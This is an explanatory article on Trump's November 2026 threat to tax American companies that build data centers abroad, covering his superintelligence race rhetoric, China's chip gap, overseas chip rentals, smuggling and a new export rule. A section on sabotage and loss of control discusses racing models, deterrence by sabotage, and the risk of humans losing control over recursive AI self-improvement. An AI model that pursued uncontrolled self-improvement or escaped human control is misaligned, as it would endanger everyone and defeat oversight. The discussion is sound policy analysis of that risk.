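# Why Trump tied his November 2026 threat against data centers abroad to a superintelligence race with China

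## What Trump said on 20 November 2026, and the Shenzhen summit before it

On 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump said at a White House news conference that he would bar American companies from building data centers in other countries, or make those that did pay "a tremendous tax". He gave as his reason competition with China over "super intelligence", or SI, his administration's name for all artificial intelligence since September. He gave no tax rate or starting date, and said his officials were hearing of the plan for the first time. The day before the news conference, he had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen, China.

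A data center is a building full of servers, with the power and cooling they need to run. AI companies use data centers to train models and then to run the finished models, which is called inference. During training, thousands of chips process very large amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. Inference happens every time someone sends the model a request. According to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026), a Reuters report, a penalty on foreign sites could complicate the worldwide expansion of AI, because data centers supply the computing power for both training and inference.

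Companies put some of that power abroad for several reasons. Distance causes delay, so developers often build close to users to make urgent tasks, such as processing a payment, go through quickly. Sending large volumes of data a long way also costs money. Some countries require companies to process certain data inside their borders, so a company with customers there needs servers there. Ina Fried of the news site Axios, in a comment printed in Bragg's *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (2026), also cites reliability. A company with sites in several places can keep its service going when one of them fails.

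A large AI data center can use as much power as a city, so companies also look for places where the grid can supply it and officials will grant the permits. In September, Trump complained on his social network, Truth Social, about a Google project in Finland and wrote that Google had gone there because it found American permits too hard to get, according to *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews.

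Network delay and data laws mostly affect inference, where a customer is waiting and the data may be private. No customer is waiting during training, and a company can train a model wherever it has the chips and power. A penalty on foreign data centers would therefore probably hurt services for foreign customers more than the development of new models, which is what people usually mean by an AI race. Trump did not distinguish between the two in any of the remarks that reporters quoted.

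Trump's threat could affect much of the American technology industry. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) noted that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, already run data centers overseas, and that Oracle has built some too. Reuters also named Equinix and Digital Realty, two American developers that operate data centers in many countries.

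### The threat in his own words

Trump spoke in the White House briefing room with Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio beside him. It was his first news conference since the midterm elections, in which Democrats had won control of Congress, and it lasted nearly an hour and a half. Rosenberg (2026), in *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference*, called it "kinda bonkers". The data center threat was a small part of the session, which also covered Iran, Ukraine, trade with Canada and Mexico, and a $50 billion overhaul of air traffic control. News outlets quoted the threat in pieces and arranged them differently, so the order of his remarks is less clear than their content.

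In the central passage, Trump first said "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers" abroad. He then said of companies that went ahead anyway that "they can", but that they would face "a tremendous tax". Rosenberg's article and Stan (2026), *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, both give the passage in this form. Stan's article, which the technology site The Next Web published a day later, is the fullest of the written accounts.

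Trump's remarks mentioned both blocking and taxing the companies, and news outlets differed on which to emphasize. Semblen's *Trump Threatens Tax on Overseas Data Centers*, which compares the coverage, shows that The New York Times put "bar" in its headline and The Washington Post put "penalties". Bragg reported that Trump would either block the companies or tax them. Inquisitr concluded that he had outlined a tax and not a complete ban. This seems the best reading, because "they can" is very hard to reconcile with a ban. Under a tax, unlike a ban, a company could still build abroad if it thought the project was worth the extra cost. Trump said in the same session that these companies "have plenty of money". If he is right, only an extremely large tax would change their plans.

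News outlets also reported other versions of the opening sentence. Reuters quoted him as refusing to allow "our companies to build data centers outside of our country". The Associated Press, in live coverage carried by WDBO's *Trump says he’ll block US companies from building data centers abroad* (2026), quoted him as saying "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries." Trump probably said both, since he tends to repeat himself with small changes and International Business Times' *Trump Threatens 'Tremendous Tax' On US Tech Firms Building AI Data Centers* (2026) prints both. Every outlet took him to mean American companies, although of these sentences only the one from Reuters includes the word "our". Many also wrote of *AI* data centers, as the Associated Press did in ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). The quoted sentences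 refer only to "data centers", which would include the payment-processing sites that Reuters mentions.

Trump said data centers could not go abroad "because China will take all of them", and he promised "tremendous penalties on companies that try and do it". In the Wall Street Journal report *Trump Says He Will Penalize Companies That Build Data Centers*, Andrews and Wegmann (2026) add that he said his administration would "fight very hard" to get the facilities built at home.

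He did not explain how China would take them, and the phrase has at least two readings. "Them" could be the buildings that American companies put up abroad, which China would somehow acquire or get to use. It could also be the industry as a whole, which would gradually move toward China once it began to leave the United States. His comparison with chips supports the second reading. Earlier leaders, he said, "allowed that to happen with chips and everything else", with results that were "very destructive to our country", and he added, in Inquisitr's longer quotation, "It's where we started going behind." Stan understood this as a complaint about chipmaking moving abroad. But the first reading also fits a concern the administration had that week. Only four days earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced American chips to limit China's use of them, a rule about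 who gets to use a particular machine.

He put the stakes in four words: "Whoever wins SI wins." What counts as winning, and what the winner gets, he left unsaid.

The chip comparison also fits awkwardly with Trump's claim to the reporters that the United States is "10 years ahead of China in chipmaking" (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them*). He credited that lead to Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies, mostly in Taiwan, to make them, so a country can lead in design after losing its factories. But Trump did not distinguish between design and manufacturing, which makes his history of the chip industry both a warning about what happens when production leaves and an example of a country that did very well afterwards.

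News outlets reported more than one motive for the threat. Reuters and The Wall Street Journal wrote that the purpose was to help the United States compete with China on AI. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reported the same purpose for Newsweek and added that Trump wanted to keep data centers and jobs in the country. The Associated Press put the economy first, connecting the threat to his belief that data center construction boosts American growth. These motives are compatible but distinct, since jobs and growth would be reasons to oppose a data center in Finland even if China had no AI industry.

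Finland was his only example. He said that "they" wanted to build a data center there and did not name the company, but he almost certainly meant Google, whose Finnish plans he had attacked in September. The quotations differ here too. Anadolu Agency, the Turkish state news service, quotes him as saying "They want to build now one in Finland", and the Hindustan Times has the same sentence without "now". Both follow it with "we're not allowing that to happen". In Bragg's article and in The Wall Street Journal, those last words come directly after the sentence about China taking the data centers. Trump may well have said them twice. If he said them only once, some of these reports put them in the wrong place, and it is unclear whether he meant that he would not let China take the data centers or that he would not let the one in Finland be built.

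Trump was harder on Finland than on the rest of the world. His general rule was that "they can" build data centers abroad but would face a tax. Reporters wrote that he flatly refused to allow the Finnish project, and Mollman wrote that the administration would not let it proceed. Finland is also a member of NATO, and Trump did not explain how China would take a data center there.

Trump then called the announcement "a breaking story". "I haven't even said that to my people," he said, "But I'm telling them now." According to Inquisitr, he added that "many of them are here", and at least Vance and Rubio were. He probably improvised the tax, but the wish behind it was older, as he had been telling Google for two months to change its mind about Finland.

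Much of what Trump said about data centers that day concerned those in the United States. Local opposition had been a strong issue in the midterms, and a CNBC survey cited by Inquisitr found that 64% of registered voters opposed an AI data center within 10 miles of their home, while 13% were in favor. Trump told such voters, "Make them pay you," and their communities too, but asked them not to shut the projects out. He described a project in Louisiana whose builders pay teachers $50,000 to get it approved, and another, in a place he did not name, where each resident receives $10,000. He also predicted that the companies would build their own power plants and that local electricity prices and taxes would fall. The appeal is connected to his threat because companies that cannot build abroad will need more sites in the United States, and they will need consent from towns that have lately been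 refusing it.

### What the announcement left out

Trump did not say how high the tax would be, when it would begin, which companies would pay it or what its legal basis would be. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Bragg pointed out that Trump had not said whether he would ask Congress for a law or rely on powers he already has. According to Semblen's summary, the news agency MercoPress wrote of "tariffs or other levies". Trump's quoted words mention only a tax and penalties, so the tariffs may be MercoPress's own interpretation.

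Even with a rate and a date, it would be unclear what counts as building and what would be taxed. "Build" could cover only new sites, or also extensions to old ones, and it is unclear how it applies to an American company that rents space in a foreign-owned building. The tax could fall on construction costs, a site's revenue or the chips inside it, and each choice would burden different companies. A tax on new construction alone, for instance, would spare the overseas sites that Microsoft and Amazon already run and hit a smaller rival that is still expanding. Trump did not exempt allied countries, and his one example suggests that he did not intend to.

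That evening the White House published a summary, *At Press Briefing, President Trump Touts Historic Wins for Americans* (2026), whose full headline also mentions health care but not data centers. According to Stan, the summary repeats the data center remarks, and none of the White House's releases from that Friday sets out a policy. So Trump's staff did not disown the threat once they had heard it, which matters somewhat given how he had introduced it, but they did not turn it into a proposal either.

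### Shenzhen

The threat came at the end of a three-day trip to the Philippines and China. On 17 November Trump was in Manila for a meeting of the Quad, which comprises the United States, Japan, Australia and India. He then met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Inquisitr dates that meeting to 19 November. Andrews and Wegmann write that he returned from the trip the same day, which is possible because Shenzhen is thirteen hours ahead of Washington.

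The leaders of the United States, China and Russia had never before held a three-way meeting. Trump said he learned this from the press. He compared the summit to Yalta, where the Allied leaders met in 1945, and told reporters there had been "great electricity" in the room. According to CBS News, he said the three had discussed the "responsibility" of being the world's largest nuclear powers. He also spoke at length about the war in Ukraine, which he said Putin wanted to end through diplomacy.

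The only outcome Trump reported on AI was that he and Xi, without Putin, had agreed to work on "joint guard rails", which ordinarily means limits or safety rules, in this case for both countries. Stan writes that he gave no details. CBS News wrote in the heading of its live entry that the two had agreed *to* joint guardrails, a stronger claim. Since Trump described no actual rules, the weaker version is safer to believe. CBS News also observed that he had firmly opposed restrictions on AI at home. If the talks with Xi ever produced binding limits, American companies might have to accept restrictions that Trump had not wanted Washington to impose.

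Trump said China was the country to talk to because it and the United States lead, and "there really is no third place".

Trump also said that Xi had "congratulated me on how well we're doing" in AI and had come round to the term "super intelligence". Rainey's report says Xi has embraced the term, while Inquisitr's says he prefers it. None of these reports quotes Xi, and all of them rest on Trump's account of a private conversation. Even if that account is exact, it is weak evidence of what the Chinese leadership thinks. Xi was hosting Trump and could have complimented him out of politeness. He could have adopted the term for the same reason, without holding any view about machines that outthink people, since the administration uses it for AI of every kind.

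Trump's remarks about the Quad may be more revealing. The group has a new joint project, an "SI accelerator", and he said the United States would take part only "on a limited basis". "We're keeping it in this country," he said. Rainey likewise reports him as insisting that the most advanced forms of the technology stay in American hands. Japan, Australia and India are partners, and two of them are treaty allies, yet his attitude toward them is much the same as toward a data center in Finland. This suggests, but does not prove, that the threat came partly from a general wish to keep AI on American soil, and that China is the reason he finds easiest to give. He could believe that anything he shares with a partner will eventually reach China, but he did not say so in the remarks that reporters quoted.

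Bragg thought Trump seemed torn between praising Xi and warning of the threat from China. In one news conference, Trump called the relationship among the three leaders "fantastic", passed on Xi's congratulations and announced joint work on safety. He then said China would take every data center that American companies let out of the country.

Rivals do make rules together, so some of this is less contradictory than it sounds. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while each was building more of them, and Trump had just been talking about the responsibilities of nuclear powers. If only two countries matter in AI, as "no third place" suggests, then China is both the competitor to beat and the only government whose agreement to a limit would be worth much.

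Trump's claims about who is ahead are harder to reconcile with his threat. He reported a ten-year lead in chips and congratulations from his main rival, which makes an emergency tax on his own country's companies seem unnecessary. Mollman presents the tax as part of an effort to stay ahead of China, and protecting an existing lead is a coherent reason for it. The chip story then serves as a warning, because the country was ahead once before, let the industry go and fell behind. But the argument still depends on the claim that data centers in places like Finland would end up serving China, and Trump offered only the comparison with chips to support it.

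## Why the administration says that whoever wins AI wins

In Trump's claim that "Whoever wins SI wins," "SI" is his government's name for AI of every kind. Researchers have long used the similar term "superintelligence" only for a machine that would outperform people at nearly everything. The claim is more plausible about such a machine than about the whole AI industry.

### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

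Trump signed the naming order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Another clause, quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. But existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and agencies have to comply only as far as the law permits, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

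The new name became policy in about a week. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump pitched it at the United Nations General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation. On 4 December Trump called it "a much more accurate term", though he added that the technology might sometimes be "too super", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

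The order borrows its definition of SI from the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The most capable model in the world qualifies, and an email spam filter probably does too. Trump's first AI order of this term, from January 2025, used the same provision to define "AI" (Federal Register, 2025), so SI now has the legal meaning that AI had then. The new order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress, a task that Dickey lists among the order's main requirements in *AI by any other name?*. The deadline was 28 November, eight days after Trump threatened the data center companies, so the borrowed definition still applied when he spoke.

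The research meaning is older. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Giella notes that AI companies' definitions differ somewhat but typically refer to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some members of Congress also use the word in this sense. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as a ban on "one type of AI". Under the order's definition, their ban would cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu has since promised that Congress will keep "SI" for models at or near the higher bar.

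A race to superintelligence in the research sense would end, at least in principle, when someone built the first such machine. The race in the order's sense has no such endpoint, because it covers chips, data centers, models and everything people do with them, and a country can lead in some of these while trailing in others. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the administration says that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and presents faster data center permits, technology exports and a competition for schoolchildren as part of the effort. Those are ordinary goals for an industry, and it's hard to say when a country pursuing them would have won.

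Trump probably means the whole industry most of the time, since that is how his government defines the term. His four-word claim is therefore broader and less precise than it sounds. A data center in Finland that processes payments is part of the SI race in this broad sense, but it has almost no bearing on who first builds a machine smarter than everyone.

### From the Action Plan to "I don't mind guardrails"

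The administration was making the race argument before it used the name. The January 2025 order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan. They published *America's AI Action Plan* that July under the heading "Winning the Race". HSToday's *Trump signs trio of AI focused executive orders* reports that three executive orders accompanied it. In the plan's introduction, the advisers argued that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They compared the contest to the space race and wrote that the United States "and its allies" had to win it.

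The administration's SI website now has nearly the same sentence, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "security" in place of "military". In both versions, the country with the largest ecosystem wins, so winning is a matter of degree. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than "Whoever wins SI wins", because a large country with many customers for its chips and models does have a strong influence on technical standards, much as the United States did with the internet.

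Trump has used the race to support quite different policies. In November 2025 he wrote of "a race for global technology dominance" in *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order on AI for science. A month later he signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which begins with the claim that leadership in AI will promote American security and "dominance across many domains". In August 2026 he warned towns that were refusing data centers that they were putting growth and American leadership at risk, according to *President Trump Has a Blunt Message for Those Opposing AI Data Centers* (Bolt, 2026). Two weeks later he told technology executives, "We're leading by a lot with AI", and said he wanted regulation under which they could "continue to lead", according to *Trump says any governor or mayor should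 want to welcome an AI data center* (Fox Business, 2026).

In most of these cases the race was a reason to remove obstacles for American AI companies, but in the November threat it became a reason to restrict them.

His position on safety rules has also moved. When a reporter asked in September whether the accord that AI companies had just signed at the White House was binding, he answered, "I think it's morally binding", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). In early November, Reuters quoted him in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026) as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the United States far behind China. The talk of joint guardrails with Xi came two weeks later. Trump's condition is looser than it first appears, because a country that leads "by a lot" could accept many rules before it fell far behind.

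### The argument step by step

Trump has never set the argument out in full. To get from the state of AI in 2026 to "whoever wins SI wins", he needs something like these premises:

1. Advanced AI will give the country that has it decisive economic and military power.
2. The first country to reach it will keep its lead, perhaps because AI speeds up AI research.
3. China is the only rival close enough to matter.

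If all three claims are true, there is a serious case for putting speed and relative position ahead of most other goals. Deciding where companies should build data centers takes a separate argument about how sites abroad help China or weaken the United States.

### Would advanced AI bring decisive power?

The economic case is that software is easy to copy. A country that wants more engineers has to wait decades for children to grow up and study. If an AI system can do an engineer's work, a company can run another copy as soon as it has the chips. A country with many such systems could research and produce far more than one without them, and some of the extra output would pay for more chips. The military case is that the same systems could look for flaws in an enemy's software, design weapons and direct large numbers of drones. Neither case requires a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense,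 so the premise could be true even if such a machine never exists.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give the best reply in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast it affects the world will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. Electricity is a useful precedent. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power from general-purpose technologies more by spreading them widely through the economy than by inventing them first.

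If they are right, having the best model a few months early does little for an economy whose hospitals, banks and factories take years to make use of it. A country that develops such a model later could still gain more if it puts the technology to use faster.

This reply is weaker for military uses. Within weeks, a few hundred specialists at an intelligence agency could start using a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and no hospital or factory would have to change anything. Even so, "decisive" is a high standard against a country with nuclear weapons. To dictate terms to China, the United States would need to be confident that it could find China's missile launchers and submarines or stop the missiles in flight. An AI system might eventually make that possible, but it would depend on sensors, interceptors and other equipment that take years to build, so a lead in models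 alone probably wouldn't be enough.

### Would the first country keep its lead?

Leads in technology usually shrink. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for just four years, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. Followers in AI can learn from the leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff, training their own models on its models' answers, or stealing the models.

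AI could be an exception because it can help with its own development. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs an even better one, which then does the same. People in the industry now call this recursive self-improvement. On this view, the first country to automate AI research would keep widening its lead over the others.

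Suppose, for example, that the leader automates its research seven months before its rival does, and that automation triples the pace. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has done 21 months' worth of work at the old pace, so its advantage in capability has tripled. The rival's pace then triples as well, and it passes every later milestone seven months after the leader, just as before. If each improvement also speeds up the next, the gap in capability keeps widening, but the delay is still seven months.

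Faster research makes a short lead much more valuable without making it last longer. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those months to stop the rival, for instance by crippling its computers or forcing it to accept an agreement. It is very uncertain whether seven months would be long enough. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. Automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, and if chips are the bottleneck, research may speed up much less than the number of researchers grows.

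### How far behind is China?

American AI models are months ahead of Chinese ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models are still American, with the best Chinese ones some months behind. The real gap may be somewhat larger, because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released.

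The lead in chips is longer but harder to measure. Trump first put it at ten years over China, but in a passage quoted by Rainey, he also said that Huang had put the country "literally 10 years advanced over other companies". The second claim is wrong, because Google has trained leading models on AI chips it designed itself and is far less than ten years behind Nvidia.

As a claim about China, the number depends on which part of the industry he had in mind:

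- **Design.** David Sacks, then Trump's own AI adviser, said in June 2025 that China was at most two years behind in chip design. Huang himself said that September that China was "nanoseconds behind", but he wanted permission to sell chips there and had a reason to play down the gap.
- **Manufacturing.** The Taiwanese company TSMC began mass production of what the industry calls 7-nanometer chips in 2018. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, was making comparable chips for Huawei phones by 2023, which suggests a lag of about five years. TSMC had moved on to 2-nanometer chips by the end of 2025.
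- **Machines for making chips.** The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it may not sell them to China. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in December 2024 that the ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. A year later Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, though it had not yet produced working chips.

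Fouquet's estimate is the best support for Trump's number, but it concerns Dutch machines, and the most advanced factories that use them are mostly in Taiwan. "We are 10 years ahead" is roughly defensible if "we" means the United States and its friends and "chipmaking" means the hardest machinery. An American lead of two to five years in chips as a whole fits the evidence better. These estimates are one to two years old, and China has been spending heavily to catch up.

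Computing power may also be a better measure of the lead than years, since AI developers need a lot of it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. He expected that gap to grow, and he put Huawei's total output at a small fraction of Nvidia's. These estimates are a stronger argument for an American advantage than Trump's figure of ten years. But they compare the chips each side can make, and China may be able to use more than it makes. Rainey notes that advanced Nvidia processors had recently turned up in China despite a law against selling them there.

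The figures reasonably support the premise that China is the only rival close enough to matter, if "rival" means a country that might build the best model. Trump said there was "no third place", and it is hard to name another country whose companies are only seven months behind. But countries outside the race have a lot of influence over it. The Netherlands could slow either side by withholding chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could do so by withholding chips. Russia has no leading AI company, but it has hackers and missiles, and it has good reasons to fear an American monopoly.

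### Sabotage and loss of control

Someone can accept all three premises and still think that racing is a mistake. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang make one such argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a country that saw a rival about to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to act before the project succeeded. The rival could use the machine to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of it, and everyone might suffer. The country could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centers.

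Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think a bid for dominance would invite sabotage. The belief that whoever wins SI wins makes dominance attractive, but the more firmly both governments hold it, the more reason each has to stop the other from getting there first. They oppose an open dash for a monopoly on superintelligence, but they don't conclude that the United States should stop competing. They recommend, for example, that it make more of its own chips.

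The weak point of their argument is that sabotage requires a visible target and a clear moment to strike. A nuclear missile launch is obvious, but AI progress comes in many small steps at several companies, so a government might miss the important one or disagree with its own experts about what it meant. It might also decide that an attack on American soil was too dangerous. These doubts make the standoff less stable than the Cold War one, but racing for dominance is still unsafe, because a government unsure of its rival's progress may also strike too early.

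A second objection is that racing makes people more likely to lose control of the AI itself. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a small mathematical model of the problem. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster.

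"Racing to the Precipice", a paper that models a race to build AI, found that more enmity between teams can increase the danger. Knowing how close rivals are can also increase it, because a team with a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. Taken literally, "Whoever wins SI wins" puts enmity close to 1, the level at which a team considers a rival's victory as bad as an AI disaster. The model is very simple, and it assumes that the first powerful AI settles everything, a disputed premise that anyone who makes Trump's argument already accepts.

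Some people building these systems share this worry. Giella quotes a recent warning from Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", the process that is supposed to make the leader's advantage last. A country that relied on this process to stay ahead would be taking the risk Wang describes.

Supporters of racing reasonably answer that American caution alone would not remove the danger. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the first very powerful AI might come from a Chinese developer that had taken no more care. This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but a weaker one to limits that both countries accept. It also depends on how close China is, because in the model a team with a large enough lead can be careful and still win. If Trump is right about the ten years, the United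 States has plenty of time for guardrails.

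## How data centers abroad could help China

Even if winning the AI race matters as much as Trump thinks, a data center in another country hurts the United States only if China gets something out of it. Trump's whole explanation of how that would happen was "China will take all of them." The sentence could mean several things:

- Chinese companies will use the computing power, most likely by renting it over the internet.
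- China will get hold of the chips in the buildings, or copies of the AI models that run on them.
- Chinese companies will win the business of building and running data centers around the world.

Trump did not choose between these worries. The news agencies leaned toward renting. Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026) and the Reuters report in The Express Tribune both end with Washington's efforts to stop China from using American chips in third countries. The choice matters because a ban on American construction abroad would limit renting a little and theft to some extent, but if the worry is about business, it would probably help China.

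### Renting chips in a third country

American companies need a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, confirmed in guidance on 31 May that this restriction also covers Chinese companies' branches elsewhere. The bureau had left this unresolved for about a year after it stopped enforcing a broader chip rule from the Biden administration. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it is unclear how many chips were exported in that time.

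ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips for its own data center in Norway, but until this November it could rent them there. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion in January 2009 that export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014. Export controls deal with goods, software and technical knowledge that cross a border, and renting a chip does not move it across one.

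A data center company from outside China buys the chips legally and installs them in, say, Norway. A Chinese developer leases some of them, perhaps through a subsidiary in Singapore. Its engineers log in from Beijing, upload their code and training data, and download the finished model, without any of the chips going to China.

Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance was renting 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway from Nscale, a British company. Formally, the customer was Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore that accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. Nscale did not name ByteDance in its filing to sell shares in the United States.

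The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 older Nvidia chips in about two months. The chips in Norway have roughly two and a half times as much raw computing power, so they could probably train a similar model in under a month. But V3 dates from 2024, and training a leading model now takes far more computing power.

Nscale has signed bigger deals, worth about $3 billion, with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* (2026) describes them as secret. ByteDance already uses Nscale's sites in Iceland and Norway. Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), which adds that Nscale's agreements are at different stages.

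In the largest reported deal, Tencent will pay $7 billion to rent 100,000 advanced chips in data centers outside China from the American company Oracle. Dina (2026) reported this in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, citing the Financial Times. If those chips were B200s, and Tencent could connect them all and run them at 40% of their top speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. The Biden-era rule treated that amount of computation as the frontier for training a model.

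These rentals are the best evidence for Trump's statement. Some of China's leading AI developers use data centers abroad, at least one large American company rents to them, and they evidently value the access. Chinese companies hurried to reserve Nvidia chips in foreign data centers in early November, expecting Washington to tighten the rules, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report.

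### Smuggled chips

China also gets restricted chips through intermediaries, a practice export officials call diversion. A company in a country where the sale is legal orders servers and declares that it will use them there. After delivery, it or a partner ships them on to China, often with false paperwork. The manufacturer sees an ordinary sale to Southeast Asia, and nothing looks wrong unless someone later visits the declared site and counts the servers.

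The largest criminal case of 2026 concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March, prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a Southeast Asian company. Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion went on to China, AsiaOne reports. No court has convicted the defendants.

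Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. American officials suspect that it also sent chips to China itself, which it denies. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through the city to Malaysia. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed. According to a headline on the page of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, those ties made possible more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. Since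 Megaspeed also rented chips out, that figure may not measure smuggled hardware.

Chips reach buyers whom Washington has blacklisted. In October a Chinese university with deep ties to the military bought Nvidia H200 chips, according to procurement records that AsiaOne cites. Traders in China's gray market have since begun stockpiling chips.

Neither big case involved an American cloud company's own data center. The suspected intermediaries were Southeast Asian companies. Google or Microsoft could in principle resell servers from a foreign site, but they need the chips to run the site, and they would risk a great deal because they depend on the U.S. government for export licenses. Barring American companies from building abroad would therefore leave the known smuggling routes open, and it might even bring the intermediaries more customers.

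### The rule of 16 November 2026

Four days before Trump's threat, the Commerce Department released a rule on both problems, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. According to the department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using "data centers in third countries" to get around existing chip restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November.

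Under the main part of the rule, anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or moves them from one foreign place or use to another, now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that gives certain companies a large amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A Chinese company can therefore no longer avoid the restrictions by using a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule applies wherever the data center is, including Norway, Iceland and Malaysia. The bureau will review applications case by case, so it can still approve them.

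The rule also covers changes of use. If a data center buys chips for European customers and later rents them to Tencent, its owner or operator then needs a license. Data centers that were already serving customers like Tencent have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

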